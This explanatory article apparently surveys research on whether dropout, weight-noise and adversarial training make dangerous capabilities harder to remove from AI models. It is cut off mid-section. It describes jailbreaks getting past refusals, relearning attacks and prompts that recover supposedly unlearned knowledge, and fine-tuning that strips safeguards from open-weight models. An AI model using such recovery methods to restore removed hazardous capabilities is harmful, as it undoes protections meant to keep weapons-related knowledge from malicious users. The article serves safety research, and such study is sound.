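# Does robustness training make dangerous capabilities harder to remove from AI models?

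## What removing a capability means, and how robustness training could get in the way

Removing a capability means changing a trained AI model so that it can no longer do a particular thing but keeps its other abilities. The usual example is removing knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Robustness training refers to techniques that keep a model working when something disturbs it, such as a missing component, a random error in its stored numbers or an input designed to fool it. The two aims may conflict, because a model that keeps working when parts of it fail might also keep a dangerous capability when a developer deliberately takes out a part to remove it.

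A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result called its activation. Training adjusts the weights. A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on smaller sets of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

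### Why developers want to remove a capability

A model trained to refuse still has the hazardous knowledge in its weights, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past the refusal. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that removal is safer because a jailbroken model without that knowledge has little to give a malicious user. The argument is about closed models, which a company runs on its own servers and can alter before anyone uses them.

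The case for removal is more pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users can fine-tune away these models' safeguards and that developers cannot recall the weights after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

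A developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) rates this among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because undoing it often takes much more computation than undoing protections added later. However, the institute's tests on protein models found that filtering does not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. If a model already has the dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to train a new one from scratch on filtered data, which is very expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper substitute that changes the existing weights, by further training or direct editing, to remove the data or the capability.

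Researchers use a "forget set" of examples to specify what a model should lose and a "retain set" to specify what it should keep. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that people use "unlearning" for two goals. One is to erase the influence of the examples in the forget set, as when a person asks a company to delete their data. The ideal result is the model that training without those examples would have produced. That model may still answer questions about them correctly, because it learned the same pattern from similar examples. The other goal is to erase the whole behaviour that the examples illustrate, including every instance outside the forget set. Removing a dangerous capability requires this broader erasure, because deleting the influence of one virology paper achieves little if a hundred others teach the same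 method.

### Three ways to take a capability out

The most common way to remove a capability is fine-tuning. In the simplest version, gradient ascent, the developer runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting that text. The developer usually trains on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage. Li and colleagues offer a subtler method, RMU, which pushes the model's internal activations away from their original values when it reads hazardous text and keeps them near those values when the text is harmless.

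Ablation is a more targeted method that switches off part of a network, such as a neuron, a layer, a direction in the space of activations or an attention head (a component that moves information between words). Researchers mostly use it to see what depends on that part, but a permanent ablation can also remove a capability. This first requires localization, which means finding the parts that carry the knowledge.

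The third route, model editing, rewrites a stored fact. A fact here is typically a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France", and an edit changes the weights so that the model supplies a different object. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that editing and unlearning can both work by first locating the relevant part of the model and then changing it. Some methods therefore count as both editing and unlearning.

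The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that after successful removal, a model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even under attacks designed to extract knowledge, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, or after a small amount of fine-tuning. Many methods only suppress knowledge, blocking its output but leaving it in the weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes how a model can seem to have forgotten something in standard tests but still recall it when given changed questions or strategic prompts. A relearning attack is a harsher test, which briefly fine-tunes the model to measure how quickly the removed knowledge returns.

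Most studies of hazardous knowledge rely on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark released by Li and colleagues. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Publishing real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover its precursors, related topics and components. Each question has four options, so a model without any of the knowledge should score about 25%. After trying to remove the knowledge, researchers look for WMDP scores to fall towards that level while scores on a general test such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, change little. A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the knowledge into a working plan. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but this inference is weaker when a developer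 has just trained the model to fail such questions.

### Three kinds of robustness training

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method, dropping each hidden neuron with probability one half so that no neuron could rely on any particular other one being present. After training, the network uses all its neurons. The paper ends with an analogy from evolution that helps explain the worry about removal: a function is more robust when an organism can achieve it in several alternative ways, each using a few genes, than when it depends on one large set of co-adapted genes.

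Weight-noise training makes a behaviour survive random changes to the weights. *Noisy Machines* (Zhou, 2020) explains that engineers wanted it for analog chips, whose physical components introduce errors into the weights. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) adds fresh random noise to the weights each time the network computes an output during training, then applies the resulting update to the noise-free weights.

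Adversarial training trains a model to withstand the worst small disturbance that the trainer can find, whether in the inputs, the internal activations or the weights. Let *L* be the model's error, *w* its weights and *x* an input. Weight-noise training lowers the average of *L*(*w* + noise, *x*), while adversarial training on inputs lowers the maximum of *L*(*w*, *x* + *d*) over all disturbances *d* below a set size. Language model developers also use the term more loosely, for collecting or constructing attacks such as jailbreak prompts and training the model to respond to them safely.

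Current practice differs sharply between the three. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, influential language models of 2018 to 2020, all used 10% dropout, while the later LLaMA models report none, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025). Among the models released in between, GPT-3 and OPT kept dropout and PaLM used it only in fine-tuning, according to *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026). *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives Qwen2.5 as an example of current models whose developers often switch it off. Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorizes a small training set. A model that reads a vast amount of text once hardly overfits, and Liu and colleagues found that dropout then makes it slightly worse.

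Dropout could return to use in language models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports clear gains from dropout of 10% or 30% in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, when training repeats the same data many times. Elhoushi and colleagues argue for a version of dropout that skips whole layers at random. In experiments on models of up to 8.2 billion parameters, they found that it could save up to a quarter of the training computation with similar or lower error.

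Noise training for analog hardware is still a niche practice. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), work on language models for such chips has been limited to models with one to three billion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that adversarial training, by contrast, is used in almost all state-of-the-art models. Developers apply it mainly after pretraining, when the model already has most of its knowledge.

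### Four things called redundancy

Strictly, redundancy means that several parts of a network can each support the same behaviour, so losing one does little to weaken that behaviour. People also use the word more loosely, and the differences matter to anyone trying to remove a capability. For example, suppose four neurons in a toy network each add something to a score for one dangerous fact, and the network outputs the fact whenever the score reaches 1. A developer then removes neuron 1.

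| How the network stores the fact | Contributions of neurons 1 to 4 | Score without neuron 1 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one place | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The fact is gone |
| Duplicate copies | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | The fact stays until neuron 2 goes too |
| Dormant backup | 1, 0, 0, 0, but neuron 2 rises to 1 when neuron 1 falls silent | 1 | The fact stays until neuron 2 goes too |
| Spread thinly | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | The fact stays until any second neuron goes |
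| Entangled | 1, 0, 0, 0, and a harmless fact also needs neuron 1 | 0 | Both facts are gone |

Duplicate copies can mislead a developer who tests one neuron at a time. Switching off either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone changes nothing, so neither looks important, though a recording of activity would show both at work. If neuron 2 is a dormant backup, a recording would not show it either, because it is inactive until neuron 1 is damaged. Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network compensate in this way for an ablated part.

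No neuron holds a copy of the thinly spread fact, since none could produce it alone. The surplus protects it, because the neurons contribute a total of 1.6 when 1 would be enough. If each neuron contributed 0.25, the information would be spread just as widely, but losing any one neuron would destroy the fact. So evidence that a model distributes knowledge over many units does not establish that the knowledge would survive the loss of some of them.

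Entanglement means that the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share weights or directions. It is not strictly redundancy, because in the toy network the removal works at the first attempt. It is on the list because it also makes removals go badly, and readers cannot distinguish it from the other items if an experiment reports only that "removal was harder."

### Three meanings of "harder to remove"

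*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists several dimensions for judging an unlearning method. Three of them correspond to different meanings of "harder" to remove.

Removal can become harder in three ways. It may take more effort, with more components to find, more training steps and more computation. Duplicate copies and dormant backups of a capability add to this work directly, but a determined developer can still do it. Removal may also do more damage to other abilities. This happens when the capability is entangled with them, and it can happen when the capability is spread thinly across many neurons, if disabling enough of them also disables parts that other abilities use. Finally, removal may look complete but be easier to reverse. This matters most for models with open weights, which an attacker can fine-tune for as long as they like.

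Easy recovery is the least reliable sign of redundancy. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the duplicate-copies network until the fact disappears, and both neurons end at 0.49. The score is 0.98, and a slight push brings the fact back. A network with a single copy, lowered from 1 to 0.98, is just as close to recovery. In both cases the knowledge returns quickly because training stopped as soon as the output vanished. Fast recovery can also happen without any special robustness training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) finds that a few steps of fine-tuning can reverse current unlearning methods in general. The relevant question is therefore whether robustness training makes recovery faster than it already is.

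### The hypothesis in three links

The claim that robustness training makes dangerous capabilities harder to remove is a chain, and each link could fail while the others hold.

1. Robustness training creates redundancy in the way a model stores knowledge.
2. Redundancy defeats removal, in at least one of the three senses.
3. Both of these hold for dangerous capabilities in current language models.

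Liu and colleagues propose the first link for dropout, suggesting that it leaves "multiple independent copies of facts" in a model. The cleanest test would train pairs of models that differ only in the robustness technique, then ablate parts of each and count how many must be removed before a behaviour fails. The experimenter would also have to show that separate parts can each produce the behaviour alone. Surviving random damage would not be enough evidence of copies, because dropout trains models to withstand such damage, and a model that spread a fact thinly across more parts than it needed would survive as easily as one with true copies.

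To test the second link, researchers would need to apply the same removal method, at the same strength, to models with different amounts of redundancy, and measure effort, damage and recovery separately. The result may depend on the method. An ablation that misses neuron 2 leaves a complete working copy behind. Fine-tuning weakens both active duplicates at once, because both contribute to the output it is reducing, but it doesn't weaken a silent backup, which contributes nothing to that output. Studies of ablation therefore cannot show what happens under fine-tuning. A capability can also return when no copy survives. Barez and colleagues warn that models may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge they kept.

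The third link needs evidence from models of current size, trained with current methods, and on the kind of hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. Experiments on image classifiers or on the capitals of countries can show that a mechanism exists, but a dangerous capability combines many facts and skills. Timing also matters. Dropout in pretraining acts while knowledge is forming, but most recent models don't use it. Adversarial training is nearly universal and mostly happens after pretraining, so it would have to rearrange knowledge that is already in place. Applying the same removal method to a model before and after adversarial training would test that directly.

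## Dropout: copies, ablation and editing

The argument that robustness training makes networks store information redundantly is easiest to make for dropout. Dropout disables random neurons at every training step, so a network will make fewer mistakes if no important information depends on a single neuron. In most experiments on small networks, dropout helped them withstand damage, but results are mixed on whether it adds much to the redundancy that networks develop anyway. There is less evidence on language models, and the most direct test changed facts rather than removing them.

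### A simple model of copying

As an illustration, suppose that a single neuron can store a fact and that a network can keep *k* copies of that neuron. Dropout silences each neuron independently with probability *p*, so it silences all the copies at once with probability *p*ᵏ. If *c* is the average loss (the error that training tries to reduce) from having no working copy, the expected loss is *c*·*p*ᵏ. One more copy lowers it to *c*·*p*ᵏ⁺¹, a reduction of *c*·*p*ᵏ·(1−*p*).

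Each copy also carries a penalty, because it takes up a neuron that could have stored something else. Training should add copies as long as the saving exceeds this penalty. If *c* = 1 and the penalty is 0.005, then with a dropout rate of 0.1, the second copy saves 0.09 and the third saves 0.009, but a fourth would save only 0.0009, so training stops at three. With a rate of 0.3, the fifth copy saves 0.0057 and a sixth would save 0.0017, so training stops at five. Without dropout, a second copy saves nothing.

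| Dropout rate in training | Copies of each fact | Facts lost after ablating a random 10% of neurons | After ablating 50% | After ablating 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.1% | 12.5% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.001% | 3% | 33% |

The copies protect well against random damage, which is what dropout prepares a network for. They protect much less against a developer who can find them, since removing them all would take three or five ablations instead of one. The bigger risk is that the developer finds one copy, removes it and doesn't look for the others.

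The model also suggests that dropout would copy common facts more than rare ones, because *c* depends on how often the fact is needed in training. If a fact comes up so rarely that *c* is 0.01, then at a dropout rate of 0.1 the benefit of a second copy is 0.0009, which is too small to justify storing it, so the network keeps only one. Hazardous knowledge probably makes up a small part of most pretraining data, so by this reasoning dropout would duplicate it less than it duplicates grammar or the names of capital cities.

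The weakest assumption is that a network copes with dropout by storing whole copies of what it learns, because copying is wasteful. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) treats dropout as noise that erases a fraction *D* of a layer's neurons. If the layer could carry an amount of information *C* without dropout, then with good error correction it can still carry about *C*(1−*D*). A dropout rate of 0.1 would therefore reduce capacity by about 10%, whereas storing everything three times would use up two thirds of it. A network that learned an efficient code would spread each fact thinly over many neurons, with some surplus. Dropout therefore favors some redundancy, but not necessarily complete copies.

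### Ablation up to the dropout rate and beyond

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) similarly argued that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies as it needs to survive the dropout rate used in training, so heavier damage should still hurt it. To test this, they trained small networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% to recognize handwritten digits. Some networks learned from the correct labels, and others from randomly shuffled labels that they could only memorize. The researchers then silenced neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training images.

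None of the networks lost much accuracy while the share of silenced neurons was below the dropout rate. Above that rate, the networks that had memorized random labels soon began to fail, while those trained on correct labels kept much more of their accuracy.

The results for random labels fit the idea of minimal copying. The results for correct labels fit it less well, because networks trained at all three dropout rates were about equally robust. If dropout had been the main source of their redundancy, the networks trained with 30% dropout should have withstood more damage than the others. More likely, a general pattern, such as the shape of a 7, takes up little of a network's capacity, so random damage often misses it whatever the dropout rate.

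A dangerous capability probably includes both arbitrary details and general patterns. A particular temperature or reagent is arbitrary, like a random label, while the ability to plan an experiment is more like a general pattern. Dropout might therefore stop protecting the arbitrary details soon after the share of neurons ablated exceeds the dropout rate used in training. This extrapolates from digit recognition. Morcos and colleagues also ablated neurons at random, whereas a developer would look for the neurons the capability depends on.

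Morcos and colleagues also found that another training technique, batch normalization, made image classifiers consistently and substantially better at withstanding ablation. Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations according to their average and spread over a batch of examples, and developers use it to make training faster and more stable. Classifiers trained with it also had individual units that were less specialized in single classes of image. Language models generally use other kinds of normalization, so the finding may not carry over to them. It does show that a training technique can create redundancy even when developers use it for reasons other than robustness.

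Removing a capability means removing a particular ability, and overall accuracy can hide the loss of one. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured accuracy on each class separately in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating the ten most informative units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units made almost no difference.

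This version of AlexNet used dropout in only two of its final layers. Zhou and colleagues trained another version that also had 50% dropout on the fifth convolutional layer. Removing any single unit from that layer now did far less damage to any class, which suggests that dropout had spread the information about each class across many units. Fewer units responded to a recognizable concept such as a bed, so a developer would find it harder to identify the right unit to remove.

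However, the fourth layer, which had no dropout, changed in the opposite direction. Losing one of its units now did more damage to individual classes than before. The network seems to have compensated for unreliable units in one layer by relying more on particular units in the layer below. A developer could exploit this by ablating units in the fourth layer instead. That would be harder in a model like BERT, which has dropout throughout. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the ten-unit ablation on the version with extra dropout, so their results don't show how many units a developer would have to remove.

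*Neuron Shapley* (2020) comes closer to testing deliberate removal. It ranks the filters (roughly equivalent to neurons) in an image network by how much each contributes to accuracy in combination with the others. The researchers trained a network on photographs of celebrities' faces with 50% dropout on its filters, then removed the most valuable filters first. The network withstood this better than one trained without dropout, but removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its performance. However, the experiment damaged the whole network, and a developer who wants to remove one capability has to keep the others working.

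### How much redundancy does dropout add?

Surviving ablation is indirect evidence of redundancy. Some researchers instead calculate how much information about the right answer can be read from any one of several neurons. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) separates this redundant information from unique information, which only one neuron carries, and synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons together. Silencing one neuron can destroy unique or synergistic information, so dropout disrupts both. Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers of small networks trained on two logic tasks.

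*RED* (2021) offers evidence of more literal duplication. The RED method shrinks networks partly by merging redundant neurons. Its developers expected dropout to leave fewer neurons to merge, since dropout discourages neurons from depending on one another. But when they applied dropout to the last layer of an image classifier, RED could merge away more of the network on average than without dropout, though the results varied widely over ten runs.

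If redundancy takes up capacity, then dropout should leave room for fewer distinct pieces of information. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports results consistent with this. The researchers estimated the number of "effective features" in small networks, which is roughly how many neurons a network would need if each one stored a single feature without interference. Dropout reduced this number by up to half. The reduction was sharp in narrow networks and milder in wide ones, as expected if capacity was the limit. The researchers suggest that redundant encoding displaced less essential features, but they call the analysis preliminary. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may simply have learned less.

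The strongest evidence against a large effect comes from Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They studied ResNet50, an image classifier whose second-to-last layer has 2,048 neurons. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of a random subset of those neurons and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. They measured redundancy as the share of neurons they could discard while keeping at least a chosen fraction of the full accuracy. To keep 90% of it, they could discard 90% of the neurons when the task was to recognize ten kinds of object, but only 20% when it was to recognize 102 kinds of flower.

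Nanda and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8 on that layer. They expected dropout to increase redundancy, but it had "almost no effect". The width of the layer mattered much more. When the layer had only eight neurons, nearly all were necessary. They suggest that any sufficiently wide layer may become redundant, whatever the training method.

These findings are compatible with the ablation results because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset, so they measured whether the surviving neurons still contained the information. An ablation experiment leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it measures whether the network can still use the information that survives. Dropout may do little to spread information that a wide layer already spreads, but it may train later layers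 to work when some of that information is missing. The difference matters to developers because a network that fails after an ablation may still hold the information in its remaining neurons, and a little fine-tuning could make it usable again.

Other work also suggests that much redundancy develops without dropout. *Shannon observables* (2025) found that redundancy in image classifiers trained without dropout rose sharply during the first pass through the training data. Using dropout on a layer did make the network less vulnerable to losing single neurons in that layer. Self-repair also occurs in language models trained without dropout. Training without dropout therefore doesn't give a developer a model that stores each piece of knowledge in one place.

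### Editing facts in BERT

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether dropout makes a language model's knowledge harder to change, in the same study that proposed the idea of multiple copies. They pretrained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, on the same ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, some with 10% dropout and some with none. The main text refers to BERT-base but the appendix refers to the larger BERT-Large, so the size of the edited models is unclear.

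The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset that words each relation in several ways. The researchers shuffled the answers within each relation and used two methods to make the models give the new answers. For example, a model might have to learn the wrong capital for every country. They set aside some of the wordings for testing, because a model's knowledge has not really changed if it gives the new answer to only one wording.

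MEND, the first method, starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use, which indicates how each weight should change to make the new answer more likely. A small auxiliary network converts this gradient into a different weight change. The researchers train this network to make the model give the new answer without changing its answers to unrelated questions.

ReFT learns a small adjustment to the model's activations as the model processes a sentence, and leaves the weights unchanged. In this experiment, it adjusted the activations of the first and last tokens of each sentence at four layers, and only within a few directions of the activation space, to limit side effects.

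With enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often on the models without dropout. The difference held across five training runs with different random seeds, and the probability of one this large arising by chance was below 0.0001. That probability doesn't measure the size of the difference, which the paper shows only in a graph. The paper describes the models without dropout as "slightly more editable". With ReFT, there was no significant difference.

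Liu and colleagues attribute the MEND result to the multiple copies, which would give an edit more to change, but they did not look for the copies. A fact spread thinly over many weights could be harder to edit for the same reason. The models without dropout were also better at their pretraining task, and a better model may respond more precisely to an edit. One way to check this would be to stop training the models without dropout a little earlier, so that all the models compared have equal pretraining loss.

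The MEND scores are also ambiguous because the test contained equal numbers of altered and unrelated relations. A lower score could mean that the edits failed to produce the new answers or that they changed other facts. The first problem would make removal less effective, while the second would make it more damaging.

Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference with ReFT to the way it confines each edit to separate directions, which makes the distance between stored facts less important. A simpler possible explanation is that ReFT intervenes on activations as late as layer 11 of BERT-base's 12 layers. By then the model may have combined the contributions of any copies into one answer, which ReFT can overwrite without locating each copy. The researchers also trained the ReFT edits one relation at a time but all the MEND edits together, which may have made MEND's task harder.

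If this explanation is right, it is not very encouraging for removal, because an edit that overwrites the answer near the end of a model suppresses the original fact but leaves it in the weights. With an open-weight model, a user could delete the ReFT adjustment and get the original model back. If dropout doesn't hinder a method, that may be only because the method doesn't erase anything.

The experiment also did not test removing a dangerous capability. Liu and colleagues replaced one answer with another, while removing a capability means leaving the model with no useful answer across many connected facts and skills. Replacement may be easier, because the new answer only has to outweigh the old one. They edited only the BERT models, although they also pretrained two sizes of Pythia, a model that generates text as current chatbots do, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The experiment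 is good evidence that dropout can make one kind of weight editing slightly less successful in a small model, but weak evidence about why.

### Can a network hold copies and still be modular?

A capability would be easier to cut out of a modular network, one that divides into groups of neurons with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) found that training with dropout made networks more modular. The paper explains why one might expect the opposite. If any neuron can vanish during training, each neuron should draw on many earlier ones instead of relying on a few, which would tie the whole network together. The researchers could not explain the result.

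In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, a later version of the same work, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments on more kinds of image classifier. They treated the size of each weight as the strength of a connection between neurons, and used an algorithm to divide each network into 12 clusters of neurons. For each cluster, they divided the total strength of the connections leaving it by the total strength of all its neurons' connections. They judged the division by the sum of these fractions, called the normalized cut or n-cut. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division.

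Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. The table converts Filan and colleagues' results for pruned networks into this average. They pruned the networks by deleting up to 90% of the weights, starting with the least important.

| Pruned network and task | Share leaving the cluster, without dropout | With dropout |
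|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 74% | 70% |
| Fully connected, items of clothing | 72% | 68% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 87% | 86% |
| Small convolutional, items of clothing | 86% | 83% |
| Larger convolutional, photographs of objects | 68% | 53% |

Networks trained with dropout were easier to divide in every row, though the effect was slight in the small convolutional networks. None of the networks was modular in an everyday sense, as more than half of each cluster's connection strength led outside it. Much of the effect depended on pruning. Before pruning, dropout made little difference to the fully connected networks, and it made the larger convolutional network harder to divide, raising the share leading outside from 68% to 74%. Pruning this heavily is not a standard part of training, so the table is weak evidence about ordinary models.

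These results need not conflict with the idea that dropout scatters knowledge, because the n-cut measures only how strongly neurons connect, not what they store. A network made of two unconnected halves, each containing a complete copy of the same fact, would have an n-cut of zero, the lowest possible. Dropout might even encourage this arrangement, because copies that share no neurons are less likely to be damaged together.

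How easily the copies can be removed depends on where they are. If they all sit in one cluster, a developer could remove them by cutting out that cluster, along with anything else stored there. Cutting out one cluster would leave the other copies in place if each cluster has its own. Filan and colleagues did not test which arrangement dropout produces.

The 2020 version of the work contains a partial test. The researchers divided one network trained with dropout into ten clusters and switched off the part of a cluster that lay in a single layer. For some of these parts, this lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and by more than switching off any of 100 random groups of the same size in that layer. Dropout had evidently not given these parts a complete backup elsewhere in the network. Again, the test measured overall accuracy at recognizing clothing, not one piece of knowledge.

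### From editing to unlearning

No published study appears to train language models with different amounts of dropout, apply the same unlearning method to each and compare the results. The nearest evidence comes from *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), which compares examples within a model that were easy to unlearn with examples that were hard. For each example, it traces the circuit, which is the set of connections between components that the model uses to produce its answer. Easy examples tended to rely on a compact set of connections that many of them shared, while hard examples used a more varied and diffuse set, with more of the connections in the late layers.

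This correlation supports the second link in the hypothesis, that spread-out storage makes removal harder, but the hard examples may have differed in other ways, such as how often they appeared in the training data. The result does not test the first link, because the researchers did not vary dropout.

Dropout may hinder unlearning less than it hinders ablation, because fine-tuning weakens active copies together and misses only dormant backups. Neurons in the same layer can't be dormant backups for each other, because they don't receive each other's outputs. Later layers do receive the damaged signal, so dropout could still train dormant backups there. The MEND result weakens this argument somewhat, because MEND also uses the gradient and still did slightly worse on models trained with dropout.

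A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Liu and colleagues have released their code and pretrained models, so another team could take models that differ in dropout, unlearn the same facts from each, and compare how much effort the unlearning took, how much it damaged other abilities, and how easily the facts could be recovered. The models are probably too small to know much of what WMDP tests, but ordinary facts would do for a first attempt.

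They would also need to find out whether any copies existed, which they could do by ablating components in pairs. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this in a small digit-recognition network and found that ablating two units together did more harm than the sum of the harms from ablating each alone. Duplicate copies would produce this pattern, but so would a fact spread thinly across slightly more components than it needs. To distinguish between these explanations, the team would have to ablate every suspected copy except one and test the model again.

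## Noise in the weights and flat minima

Weight-noise training leaves every neuron working but adds a small random error to each weight. This favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the network's error. Unlearning also makes small changes to the weights, so this kind of training could protect a capability even if the network stores only one copy of it. Experiments with planted behaviours show that such protection is possible. Training against the most damaging nearby weights protects much more reliably than training with random noise, and there is only weak evidence that making a whole model less sensitive to weight changes protects everything in it.

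### Why noise leads to flat minima

Let *L*(*w*) be the loss of a network with weights *w*. At each training step, the trainer adds random noise *G*, drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For small noise,

*L*(*w* + *G*) ≈ *L*(*w*) + slope · *G* + ½ *G*ᵀ*HG*.

*H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Averaging over the noise removes the slope term, because positive and negative noise cancel out. In the last term, the products of noise on different weights also cancel, which leaves the squared noise on each weight, with an average of σ². The expected loss is therefore about

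*L*(*w*) + (σ²/2) · tr(*H*),

where tr(*H*), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures along all the weights. Training can lower this total by making fewer errors or by moving to a flat minimum, where the loss curves less. If σ is 0.1, a weight with a curvature of 10 adds 0.05 to the expected loss, while one with a curvature of 0.1 adds only 0.0005.

A flat minimum doesn't require redundancy, because a single copy of a behaviour can survive noise in the weights. The toy network from earlier outputs a fact whenever its neurons' contributions add up to at least 1. If one neuron contributes 3 and the others nothing, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in that contribution removes the fact only when it falls more than four standard deviations below zero, which almost never happens. Ablating that neuron still removes the fact completely.

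Because the trace is a sum, it can also hide a single steep direction. Suppose two networks have 1,000 weights each and a trace of 100. One has a curvature of 0.1 in every direction, while the other has a curvature of 100 in one direction and is flat in the rest. Random noise raises their loss by the same amount on average, but a deliberate change of length 0.1 in the steep direction raises the second network's loss by 0.5. No change of that length raises the first network's loss by more than 0.0005.

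Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for such weak spots. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimize over *w* the maximum of *L*(*w* + *e*), for all changes *e* no longer than ρ.

Finding the true maximum is impractical, so SAM approximates it at each training step. It moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. This is adversarial training applied to the weights, and it roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In practice, SAM differs less from random noise. When it calculates each step from a small batch of examples, theory suggests that it reduces average curvature more than the worst curvature, as Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic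 Forgetting*.

### Why unlearning should struggle

At the end of training, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so moving the weights a distance *r* raises the loss by about ½*r*²κ, where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. Unlearning has to raise the loss on the forget set. If robustness training has cut the curvature of that loss to a quarter, the developer must move the weights twice as far to raise it by the same amount.

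Moving the weights further takes some extra computation, but damage to other abilities matters more. Suppose that in the direction the developer chooses, the curvature of the loss is *f* for the forget set and *k* for the retain set. Raising the forget loss by *T* requires moving a distance *r*, where *r*² = 2*T*/*f*, and this raises the retain loss by *T* · *k*/*f*. If training halves both curvatures, the developer must move about 1.4 times as far but does the same damage. If it halves only *f*, the damage doubles. So flattening the loss for one behaviour should make its removal more damaging, while flattening it for everything should mainly make removal slower. This calculation holds only for small moves in a fixed direction, and a developer can look for a direction that is steep for the forget set and flat for the retain set.

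Watts and colleagues tested the effect of flatness on small language models. They pretrained some with SAM and others with AdamW, the usual optimizer, then fine-tuned them on new material and measured how much worse they became at predicting pretraining text. For models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after AdamW but by only 0.1 after SAM, though both models learned the code equally well. SAM kept its advantage among models that started with equal pretraining loss, so the advantage was not due to the SAM models having learned less in pretraining.

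They also applied SAM to a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, late in its training. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced the loss of general abilities by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics and by 40% after quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

The fine-tuning caused this forgetting as a side effect, whereas unlearning targets the abilities it removes. The researchers also found that the flatter models withstood random weight noise better. They used that noise as a stand-in for methods that edit facts, but did not test any editing method. Flatness also protected abilities that a developer would want to keep, so unlearning could do less damage to them.

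### A watermark trained under random noise

The clearest controlled evidence comes from watermarks, which are responses planted in a model to help its owner recognize a stolen copy. For example, an image classifier might be trained to label any picture with the word "TEST" on it as an airplane. A thief wants to remove this response and keep the rest of the model working, much as a developer wants to remove a dangerous capability. Researchers can plant the same watermark with and without robustness training and then compare how hard it is to remove.

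In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) used noise training to protect only the watermark in an image classifier. They trained the classifier normally on ordinary pictures. For the watermark pictures, they averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the weights, with noise levels rising in steps to σ = 1.

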